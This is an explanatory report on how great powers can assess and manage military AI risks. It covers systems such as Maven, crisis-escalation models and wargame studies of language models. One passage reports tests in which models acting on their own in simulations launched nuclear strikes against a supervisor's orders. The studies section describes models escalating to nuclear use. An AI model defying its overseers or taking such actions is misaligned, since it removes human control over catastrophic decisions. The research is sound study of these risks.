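# How great powers can identify and manage risks from military AI

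## What is military AI, and why do its risks concern the great powers in particular?

Military AI is machine-learning and other AI software that armed forces use for work ranging from data analysis to weapons control. The United States, China and Russia, which hold the three largest nuclear arsenals, all use such software and plan to use more. Most of it goes through drone footage, drafts summaries of intelligence reports, helps plan supplies, or ranks possible targets for an officer who then decides, but some of it steers weapons. In a confrontation between nuclear-armed states, even bad analysis could help start a war that neither side wanted.

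### What the software does

Surveillance was an early use of military AI. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than the military's analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed. In 2017 the Pentagon founded Project Maven to use computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, for a first pass through the footage. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery.

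The project has since produced the Maven Smart System, a platform that the data company Palantir assembles for the Pentagon. It is both a decision-support system, which sorts data and proposes targets or actions to a human who decides, and a command-and-control tool, which helps direct forces and keep track of them. In outline, a strike begins with models that scan live satellite or drone video and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. The user picks one, and an algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could reach it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result, all in one interface. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said the same sequence used to take eight or nine systems. A partnership that Palantir announced in November 2024 added a large language model, Anthropic's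 Claude. Such models let analysts ask about the data in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons predate the current AI boom. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, circles over an area and dives onto any radar whose signal it recognises. Most military drones are not autonomous weapons, because a pilot steers them and chooses what they hit.

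Cyber operations and logistics get less attention. AI can look for flaws in an opponent's networks, help write code to exploit them, or watch for intruders in a military's own networks. The terms on which the Pentagon's partners used Claude allowed offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In logistics, technical staff built AI tools during the Iran war alongside the people who run US military transport, according to Vincent's *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (2026). Stanley said in September that the department is "really good" at tactical uses but has yet to connect its supply data well enough to prepare for a fight of 90 or 180 days.

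### Where the human stands

A human is in the loop if the system cannot act until a person approves each action, as when a Maven user orders a strike. A human is on the loop if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The US Navy's Phalanx gun can work this way when it fires at incoming missiles. A human is out of the loop if they have no part once the system is running, as with a Harpy after launch.

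These labels describe a person's formal role in the system but don't specify how much that person actually controls. An officer who approves a target every few seconds is in the loop, but she may have very little idea what she is approving. Diplomats and lawyers therefore often speak of meaningful human control, which requires that the person be informed and able to change the outcome, rather than approving as a formality. States disagree on the exact definition.

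### Software that nobody can count

Military AI is a component of other systems, not a class of weapon, so satellites and inspectors can't observe it the way they can missile silos or bombers on an airfield. A drone with target-recognition software can look exactly like one without it, and an update can add or remove that software overnight. Much of the software isn't military in origin. For example, the Pentagon used versions of Claude, a commercial product, for intelligence work.

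The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which reached two courts in 2026, suggests how hard it is for outsiders to observe military uses of AI. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that these limits were purely contractual, since the company could not enforce them technically and had no direct view of how the Pentagon used its model. A developer does keep some influence through training. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the appeals court in the parallel case noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. But if a model's developer cannot see what a customer does with it on a classified network, a foreign inspector will find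 it even harder.

### What the three powers field and plan

The United States has the most combat experience with these systems, nearly all of it recent. On 28 February 2026 it began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS estimates is ten times what was possible before the system existed. The total reached 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. A Pentagon spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* that daily use at one point came to some 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In March the Pentagon ordered that Maven become a programme of record, a formal line in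 its budget. It has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network, for fiscal year 2027.

Most of these figures come from officials who are also asking Congress for money. They measure output, and don't show how many of the 13,000 strikes depended on the software or how many hit the right target. The first day's strikes killed at least 175 people at a school, reportedly because of out-of-date intelligence. The pace of the strikes didn't settle the war either. Nearly nine months on, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official, said leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The US Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023–24 provide better evidence that the software saves labour, although they didn't take place under enemy fire.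 With Maven, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

There is less evidence that AI was used in the Venezuelan case. American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026 in an operation with more than 150 aircraft (Kinnard and Price, 2026). The following month the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify this.

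The Pentagon is planning a new headquarters for uncrewed systems, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Ukraine shows no single type of drone wins wars and that the ability to adapt matters more. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets a target of initial operations by 1 October 2027. The command needs legislation from Congress, and its approved mission refers to cheap "unmanned capabilities", a category that includes many drones with a human pilot. The department has also been loosening limits in its AI contracts. In January Hegseth ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful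 use". Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions, and the Pentagon excluded it as a supply chain risk. The district court ruled for the company in August, but in September the appeals court upheld an exclusion based on a separate law.

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) describes its modernisation in three stages. Mechanisation gave it ships, tanks and aircraft, "informatization" linked them through data networks, and "intelligentization" is to add AI, both to automate operations and to help commanders decide. *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, ties the last stage to Beijing's goal of a "world-class military" by midcentury and to its hope of gaining an edge on the United States. In 2026 the major general who directs the PLA's Army Engineering University argued in a leading Chinese defence journal that algorithms should produce optimal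 plans and AI should automate decisions in real time. In July, Xi Jinping called for wider military use of autonomous technology and AI. Both statements appear in a Ukrainian news report, *Chinese military confirms the leading role of artificial intelligence in future wars* (Syzov, 2026).

It is easier to trace what AI the PLA is buying than to find out which systems work. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and found it seeking AI in every domain of warfare. A summary of the report from CSET, their research centre at Georgetown University, mentions decision support for strategic choices as well as for targeting. In one later document, the PLA sought a system that would use a model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek to command clusters of uncrewed vehicles, according to Emerging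 Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In 2025, the state arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a self-driving support vehicle that it presented as running on DeepSeek, and that September the PLA paraded the GJ-11, a stealthy combat drone, through Beijing. How much either can do without a human controller is not public.

The PLA's requests for proposals describe capabilities it wants and may not have. It has not fought a major war since 1979, and this inexperience may be part of AI's appeal. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* interprets the procurement record as evidence that China's leaders distrust their own chain of command and want AI to make up for the lack of combat practice. Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial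 intelligence* (2026) puts China behind the US overall, though one Taiwan-based analyst thought it might already lead in AI for drone swarms.

Russia is the hardest of the three to document, since much of what outsiders know comes from Ukraine, which takes apart the drones it brings down. Both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, which gives Russia a strong reason to build drones that can finish an attack after losing the link. Ukrainian officials have described versions of the Lancet, a Russian drone that circles and then dives, which lock onto a target the operator has already picked. Another drone, the V2U, apparently goes further. Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported in June 2025 that it searches for and selects targets by itself, using a Chinese-made computer module that contains an Nvidia processor. If so, it is a fully autonomous weapon that runs on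 parts anyone can buy. Russia's defence ministry has also been introducing Svod, a command system that combines reconnaissance from satellites, drones and other sources into one picture for officers in the field. In 2025 it set up a separate branch for uncrewed systems.

### Why rivalry between nuclear powers changes the problem

An American targeting error in Iran can kill many people, but Iran has no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. The same error against Chinese or Russian forces could lead to nuclear retaliation, and three features of American relations with China and Russia make it harder to contain.

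An accident involving military AI can look like an attack. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) asks what happens when an autonomous drone ship from one country collides with another's, or when an AI system launches a cyberattack against the wrong target. In April 2001, two crewed aircraft, a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane, collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans for 11 days, but each government had airmen who could describe what had happened. After a collision between drone ships, the owner may not know at first whether a faulty sensor, a software error, a hacker or an order caused it, and the other country has good reason to doubt its explanation.

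Secrecy makes it harder for a state to convince its opponent that a malfunction was real. If the state showed how its software recognises a tank, the opponent would learn how to disguise one, so neither side can open its systems to prove its claim.

No outside body can compel the United States or China to hand over a warship's software logs, whereas investigators working under international rules read the flight recorder after an airliner crashes. The United States, China and Russia can each veto any attempt by the United Nations Security Council to demand such logs.

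The political scientist John Herz described the underlying problem in 1950 and named it the security dilemma. States arm for their own safety because no higher authority protects them. Other states cannot be sure that the arms are defensive, so they arm too, and everyone may end up less safe even if nobody meant to attack. Military AI fits this pattern fairly well. A Chinese planner who watched the United States use Maven over Iran has reason to want faster decision support, if only to keep up, and an American planner who reads the resulting procurement notices then has reason to ask for more of it.

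Crisis stability, a narrower idea, means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or fears that it must. In June 1967, Egypt's air force stood largely in the open, and Israel destroyed most of it on the ground within hours. When forces are that exposed, both sides know that striking first brings an advantage. Missiles on a submarine that nobody can find have the opposite effect, because they survive to retaliate. This is one reason the PLA's long-term aim of tracking American submarines worldwide, also in the procurement documents, deserves attention.

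Inadvertent escalation happens when one side crosses a threshold that it did not know of or did not mean to cross. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to signal a Soviet submarine to surface. The crew could not tell the signal from an attack, and by one account from on board, the captain came close to using a nuclear torpedo that the Americans did not know the submarine carried.

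Governments can manage such dangers through confidence-building measures or arms control. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make states less likely to misread each other, without limiting their forces. One example is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Arms control limits the possession, deployment or use of weapons. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles and sent inspectors to verify each other's compliance. A hotline can help whatever weapons are involved, but a treaty that capped target-recognition software would need to limit something inspectors could count.

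## In what ways could military AI start or worsen a crisis?

Governments need some idea of how a crisis involving military AI would unfold before they can choose between hotlines and treaties. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson, a defence researcher at the Brookings Institution, proposes a model with four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. The model grew out of unofficial talks between experts (a Track II dialogue) that Brookings and Beijing's Tsinghua University have run since October 2019, and one American and two Chinese participants comment on it in the same piece. Sisson built it from categories, not from a record of incidents, and doesn't claim that it predicts anything. Its value depends on whether it helps the United States and China find points where someone could intervene.

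### How one incident leads to another

In the initiation phase, an AI-enabled system fails, or a government uses one provocatively, knowingly or not. Sisson lists three kinds of technical failure and four kinds of government use. The examples in the table are invented.

| Cause | What it covers | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Technical failure: identifiable error | An ordinary fault that engineers can trace | The training images left out a common type of ferry |
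| Technical failure: unidentifiable error | A fault in a model whose workings nobody can trace, or a malicious AI | A drone swarm changes course and the logs don't show why |
| Technical failure: signal distortion | Natural interference, including from space | A solar storm corrupts a drone's satellite navigation |
| Government use: intentional disruption | Corrupting, distorting, blocking or flooding another system | AI-run jammers fill a rival's radar picture with false ships |
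| Government use: intentional destruction | A cyber or physical attack | An autonomous drone shoots down a surveillance aircraft |
| Government use: accidental or unauthorised disruption | The same interference, by mistake or without orders | Jamming drones aimed at one target also blind a neighbour's patrol plane |
| Government use: accidental or unauthorised destruction | The same kinds of attack, by mistake or without orders | A local commander sends an attack drone at a ship without asking his superiors |

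In the action phase, the system does something that another state can observe. That state can't see the cause, so it may mistake a malfunction for an attack. The effect is the harm that follows. Sisson lists civilian deaths and injuries, and damage to infrastructure, armed forces or the natural environment. In the response phase, the harmed state may only try to contain the damage, or it may fight the forces it holds responsible or retaliate.

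The state may respond with AI-enabled systems of its own, which can fail or provoke in the same seven ways and begin a new cycle. The response may also repeat the original error. Human pilots don't usually all make the same mistake at once, but every drone in a fleet may run the same software, so a commander who reacts to trouble with one drone by sending ten more may be sending ten with the same fault.

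The categories overlap more than the table suggests. If waves clutter a radar image and the software then mislabels a ship, the cause is partly signal distortion and partly model error. Sun Chenghao, one of the Chinese commentators, proposes that militaries log each unexpected output so that they learn to distinguish a model's limits from outside interference. Such logs would help the system's owner, but a rival would still see only what the system did.

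### A misread ship in disputed waters

Sun suggests contested maritime zones as a case to study. The one that follows is hypothetical.

In a hypothetical case, an uncrewed American patrol boat is working near the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, which China, the Philippines and several other states claim in whole or in part. At dusk it meets a Chinese coast guard cutter with containers stacked on its deck. The boat's recognition software was trained mostly on daylight photographs, and it mislabels the cutter as a missile boat. This error initiates the crisis. In Sisson's terms it is an identifiable error, since engineers could afterwards find the gap in the training images.

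Better testing might have prevented it. The Pentagon uses the term TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification and validation) for checks that a system meets its specification and works in its intended use. Here, that would have meant trying the software on the ships that sail those waters, at every hour. No test includes every ship, so the navy could also program the boat to keep its distance and alert an operator whenever the software's confidence is low, though this wouldn't help if the software gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

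The patrol boat is instructed to approach any missile boat and track it with a fire-control radar, the kind that guides weapons. The cutter's crew detect the radar and see the boat coming. If the boat needed permission to switch the radar on, an operator could stop it. But Sun warns that in many systems the human's role amounts to formal approval, and an operator who is watching a dozen boats and sees "missile boat" on the screen may well approve. Colin Kahl, the American commentator and a former US under secretary of defense, suggests that both countries pledge to keep humans in control of routine encounters and require a person's authorisation for any use of weapons. The authorisation rule would not apply here, because the boat has only behaved as if it were about to use a weapon.

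Crews can get through such a moment safely. In January 2013, according to Japan, a Chinese frigate aimed a fire-control radar at a Japanese destroyer in the East China Sea. China denied it, and nobody fired. In the hypothetical case, the cutter's captain turns away hard and hits a Chinese fishing boat, and two fishermen drown. A minute earlier, either side could easily have prevented this. The operator could have recalled the uncrewed boat, or the captain could have slowed down and called it by radio, if someone ashore was monitoring its radio.

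China now has two dead fishermen and a recording of a weapons radar, and the US Navy blames a software error. Kahl proposes standard procedures for this kind of conversation, along with agreed ways to check that a voice or text on the crisis line is not an AI-made fake. Sun wants crisis channels to include technical means of telling a malfunction from an attack. Agreeing on the format of the message is probably easier than proving a malfunction, because the best evidence would be the boat's logs and software, which the navy wants to keep secret. Black, Eken and colleagues point out in *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (2024) that a state could attack deliberately and then blame a malfunction or a third party's sabotage.

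Suppose Beijing doesn't believe the navy. It sends a frigate to seize the patrol boat, along with AI-guided drones that jam the boat's link to shore. This intentional disruption starts a second cycle. Cut off from its operator, the boat follows stored instructions to return to port at full speed, on a course that takes it toward the frigate. The frigate's captain sees the boat coming straight at him, knows it has already aimed a weapons radar at a Chinese ship, and has perhaps a minute to decide whether to fire. If the boat had been programmed to stop its engines and drift when it lost its link, he would not have faced that decision. China could instead have had a crewed ship follow the boat at a distance while diplomats talked.

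Sun's main criticism of Sisson's model applies here. He argues that crises rarely come from one machine failure or one government's act. They more often come from several parties misreading each other. In a quiet stretch of ocean, the same labelling error would probably have led to a complaint and an apology. Sisson concedes that her model doesn't fully account for the politics around an incident.

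### What two wider maps include

Sisson's model follows one incident between states, but much of what worries other researchers isn't an incident at all. Black and colleagues, at the research institute RAND Europe, had one month in 2024 to map the strategic effects of military AI for the British defence and foreign ministries, and they interviewed 54 officials and experts. They arrived at ten priority issues:

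- **Within a country:** economic disruption, information manipulation such as deepfakes, and changes in the productivity, size and lethality of armed forces.
- **Between countries, by type of actor:** erosion of the rules-based international order, AI-enabled repression, and new power for non-state groups.
- **Between countries, by type of conflict:** changes to the balance between offence and defence, to escalation, and to nuclear deterrence.
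- **A longer-term trend:** the possible arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans at most mental tasks.

Sisson's list of seven causes leaves out a lot. Deepfakes, for example, fit poorly under it because a forged video of a general ordering an attack doesn't disrupt or destroy any system. Such a video could still mislead a government during a crisis.

AI can make a crisis more dangerous by shifting the balance between offence and defence, even if nothing has gone wrong. If it helps each side to find and destroy the other's forces before they can fire, both have more reason to strike first, as Israel had in 1967. Black and colleagues add that the same danger arises if one government merely believes the balance has shifted and fears losing its weapons unless it uses them. They find it unclear whether AI will favour offence or defence in the long run. The drones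 and sensors that guide strikes also make it harder to gather and move troops unseen, which tends to help the defender.

Sisson's crises involve only states. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch foreign ministry launched in 2023, observes in *Responsible by Design* (2025) that armed groups as well as states already combine AI with commercial manufacturing to make cheap, precise attack drones. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center note that foundation models, large general-purpose models that users can adapt to many tasks, have made military AI more affordable for smaller states, which could seldom pay to build their own. This spread makes it harder for the great powers to know who is responsible for an attack. If a militia's drone hit an American destroyer, Washington would have to decide how far to blame the state that supplied the parts,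 and that state might have known nothing about the attack. *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Black, 2026) treats proliferation and the offence–defence balance as possible sources of instability, but stresses that culture, organisation and doctrine will help determine how much AI changes the balance of power.

GC REAIM sorts risks by the setting in which an armed force uses AI: international peace and security, armed conflict, and activities outside armed conflict such as policing and counter-piracy. Within armed conflict, it separates risks to the warring parties, to commanders and soldiers, and to civilians. Sisson wrote her model to protect civilians and counts their deaths among the effects of a crisis, but looking only for the start of a crisis misses much of the harm in a war already under way. GC REAIM covers software that picks the wrong target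 in a crowded city or fails to recognise a surrendering soldier. It also covers automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The commissioners found little empirical evidence so far that using AI to identify targets reduces civilian harm.

To decide which military uses of AI need the most attention, the commissioners asked how far each differs from civilian practice, how much harm a failure could do, how heavily it relies on machine learning, and how easily its errors could spread to other systems. Command and communications, intelligence and surveillance, weapons and their platforms, and cyber and information operations ranked highest. Military medicine ranked lower because it closely resembles civilian medicine, even though failures there can kill.

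Sisson's model follows individual platforms, so it does not address the question about spreading errors. In the Spratly case, the patrol boat might have passed its label to the fleet's shared map. Officers hundreds of kilometres away would then have seen a missile boat on the map, perhaps with no sign that the software's identification was uncertain.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) divides the subject into threats, vulnerabilities and consequences. It separates institutional vulnerabilities from technical ones, which is useful because an overworked operator and a badly trained classifier need different remedies. But none of these wider lists gives a sequence of events as Sisson does, so they are better for checking what she has missed than for working out when to intervene. The RAND list also records what experts found most worrying in early 2024, which is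 weaker evidence than a record of accidents would be. GC REAIM sets a stricter standard and rejects claims about risks or opportunities that rest on what systems could "potentially do".

### When the software works as intended

Military AI can also make a crisis worse without malfunctioning. The most familiar reason is speed. If one side can find and strike targets within minutes, its opponent has less time to consult. Black and colleagues argue that a government may act hastily merely because it can't tell how much of its rival's decision-making is automated. Governments in a crisis often slow their forces down to give diplomats time, and automated operations make that harder.

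On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell about 600 points in five minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. A five-second pause in trading on a futures exchange helped stop the fall. The exchange could impose the pause because everyone trading there had accepted its rules, but no one could impose a pause on two rival navies if their AI systems began reacting to each other in the same way.

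Fast weapons don't have to mean fast political decisions, though. GC REAIM describes quick tactical choices as part of a longer cycle in which commanders and politicians deliberate. AI could even lengthen that cycle by warning leaders of an attack sooner, which would give them more time to think. The American strikes on Iran came quickly, but the conflict has lasted for months, long enough for both governments to reconsider many times. A report from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that offensive use of AI doesn't by itself raise or lower the threshold for using nuclear weapons. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, judge that autonomous weapons alone are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe (at least a million deaths across several regions) in the near term. They see much more potential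 for one where AI and nuclear weapons interact. Leaders can still choose to wait in most confrontations, so speed is probably most dangerous where a government has let machines fire without human approval, or fears that waiting will leave it unable to fight back.

Overconfidence can also lead a government to choose war, even after careful thought. Black and colleagues warn that leaders may overrate overhyped and undertested systems, and so misjudge their chances of winning or the cost of a war. They also report a concern that AI could give decisions a "superficial rationality". A screen that ranks three plans by probability of success looks authoritative even if the probabilities are poorly estimated. Because software is hard to observe, rivals have little evidence to correct such misjudgments. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), writing for OpenAI, interviewed senior national security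 leaders and found technical uncertainty deep enough to allow incompatible pictures of the future. Two rivals could each adopt the picture in which it is ahead, which would give both a reason to stand firm.

But the same uncertainty could make leaders cautious. A general who doesn't know whether his own AI will work under jamming, or what the enemy's can do, has a good reason to avoid war. Maas and colleagues note that conspicuous failures of early systems can make militaries less enthusiastic about the technology. If China's leaders do want AI to make up for inexperienced commanders, they don't sound overconfident. Governments have also been overconfident without AI. Russia apparently expected to take Kyiv within days in 2022, for example, so it is hard to say how much AI adds to the risk. The danger may be greatest after an easy success against a weaker opponent, since American planners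 can learn only so much about Chinese jamming from strikes on Iran.

Fear of falling behind may also push armed forces to field systems before testing them properly. Testing takes time, and neither side can see how much the other does, so each may suspect its rival of testing too little and feel pressure to do the same. GC REAIM finds that rapid innovation often weakens safe and responsible practices. In 2023, Maas and colleagues wrote that many militaries still lacked clear ethics or safety standards for the AI they bought or developed. If such a race takes hold, more of the technical failures Sisson describes will occur in deployed systems.

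There are good reasons to doubt that armed forces are racing in this way. CNAS (2021) called fears of an "AI arms race" overblown, because armed forces were spending fairly modest sums on AI and adopting it much as they had adopted computers and networks. Maas and colleagues added that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, struggle to buy from commercial software companies, and mostly begin by using it in logistics and maintenance, where a failure is unlikely to start a crisis.

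Maven's rapid spread through the American armed forces in 2026 has weakened that case, though quick adoption doesn't prove that anyone skipped the tests. Project Maven was almost nine years old when the Iran war began, and the army had already tried the software in large exercises. A better sign of pressure on testing came in May 2025, when Hegseth ordered cuts that roughly halved the staff of the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing. Outsiders could judge the danger better if they knew how long each system spent in trials before its first use in combat, but governments rarely publish both the date trials began and the date of first use.

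## What does the evidence show about how these systems and their users fail?

Armed forces publish little about their own trials, so most of the evidence on failure comes from outside them. Researchers have run language models through simulated nuclear crises and tested how readily cadets and soldiers follow a machine's advice. A few accidents in real operations have also become public. These accidents show the consequences of failure more clearly than any experiment, but AI's role in them is harder to determine.

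### Language models in simulated crises

A wargame puts players in the roles of governments or commanders and takes them through an invented conflict. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) gave all the roles to language models. In each game, eight copies of one model ran eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. All five models tested escalated, most of them even when the game began without conflict. In rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. No humans played, so the results couldn't show whether people would have escalated less.

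*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the choices of national-security experts and language models in a wargame. The 214 experts played in 48 teams as advisers to the US president during a crisis near Taiwan. Midway through, an American AI weapon misfires and kills members of China's maritime militia. Three OpenAI models then simulated teams in the same game. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, but GPT-4 matched them on only 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models resembled the experts less. The models were more cautious in one respect, choosing more often than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let the AI weapon do the targeting. Oddly, it made no significant difference whether the researchers described the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

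Those models are now long out of date. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash to lead two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the other's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the stated intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. A nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that took it was told that the escalation was an accident.

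In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons, and in 76% the models threatened a strategic nuclear strike. They never picked any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, even when they were losing. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level moves. A model reached all-out nuclear war only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases the accident rule turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into total war.

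Deadlines changed the results more than anything else. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline, and its win rate rose from zero to 75%. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then ordered a large nuclear campaign on the last turn. Payne cautions that each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

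The game's design limits what the 95% shows. The rules generally gave territory to whichever side had escalated further that turn, and a side that gained enough territory won. Some leaders' prompts also included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Escalation was therefore often a good strategy, and Claude, which escalated most steadily, won the most games. No officers or diplomats played by the same rules, so there is no human rate to compare with the 95%.

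### Models as advisers

A more basic objection is that armed forces use language models as advisers and don't put them in command. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the Iran war, as saying that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. Payne agrees that nobody proposes to let such models make nuclear decisions. His games therefore can't serve as a forecast. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises tests in which models acting on their own in simulations launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, but those results matter only if someone gives a model the power to act.

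But advice can do harm too, and models can influence planners well before a crisis. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey et al., 2025) reports that researchers at Xi'an Technological University have used a DeepSeek model to generate military simulations. If the simulated opponent never makes concessions, officers who train against it may learn to expect none from a real opponent.

Two studies from August 2026 tested models as advisers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, used 151 short scenarios, about half of them on escalation. The researchers put every version of each scenario to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models advised a nuclear-armed state to do nothing, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear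 weapons. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers. The models recommended nuclear threats far more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% of them a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked the same question twice could therefore get very different plans. On average, the models recommended nuclear threats or use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Part of that gap may be sensible, since states have different nuclear doctrines, and Jensen and colleagues don't call it bias. By contrast, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in which other models were most aggressive when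 playing the United States, though those scenarios covered much more than nuclear weapons.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) set a harsher test, in which the model advises a side with nuclear weapons ready to launch, the opponent has none, and a launch guarantees victory. The prompt presents this as an academic game and doesn't mention civilians or ethics. Touchent ran nine models 30 times in each condition, in four languages. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. When its side was already winning, an instruction to reason in Japanese instead of English cut launches from 93% to 37%, although the prompt stayed in English. Most of the other models launched nearly every time in any language. Touchent didn't test Chinese or Russian, and Jensen and colleagues used only English, so neither study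 shows what advice a Chinese or Russian officer would get in their own language.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, and its results differ enormously.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no time limit | Lead a nuclear power against another | Tactical weapons in 17% of its games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, with a fixed end | Tactical weapons in 100% of its games |
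| Touchent | Advise a nuclear power that can win without retaliation | Launch in 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a real nuclear-armed state in a short scenario | Under 2% of answers |

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together had about 32 chances to use nuclear weapons. If they had independently done so 2% of the time, nearly half of all games would still have included nuclear use. The rest of the difference probably comes from the set-up, because Touchent told the model in the prompt that its leaders expected it to win, and made a launch free of risk.

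A government therefore can't use these numbers to estimate how likely an AI adviser is to push it toward nuclear war. The results do show that the advice can depend on details a busy staff officer might overlook, such as a mention of a deadline or the choice of language. Newer models also seem sensitive to such details. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland with eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. All eight escalated more after wording that primed them for coercion, and an appeal to norms reduced escalation. The study counted harsh rhetoric and economic pressure as escalation, so the stakes were lower than in the nuclear games.

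### How far people follow a machine

Whether bad advice does harm depends on the person who receives it. Automation bias would make an officer accept it too easily. Algorithm aversion, the opposite fault, would make them reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than their own judgment.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on how people use AI advice in a military setting, though its participants were civilians. The researchers showed pictures of aircraft to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had ten seconds or less to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser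 had undergone extensive testing or was still in training.

In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people with the least background in AI changed their answer after an algorithm's advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know. If they are right, a short introduction to AI could leave soldiers more trusting of its advice than no training would.

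But changing an answer isn't always a mistake. In the practice rounds, participants identified just over half of the aircraft correctly, about as many as they would have by guessing, so they had little to lose by listening to advice.

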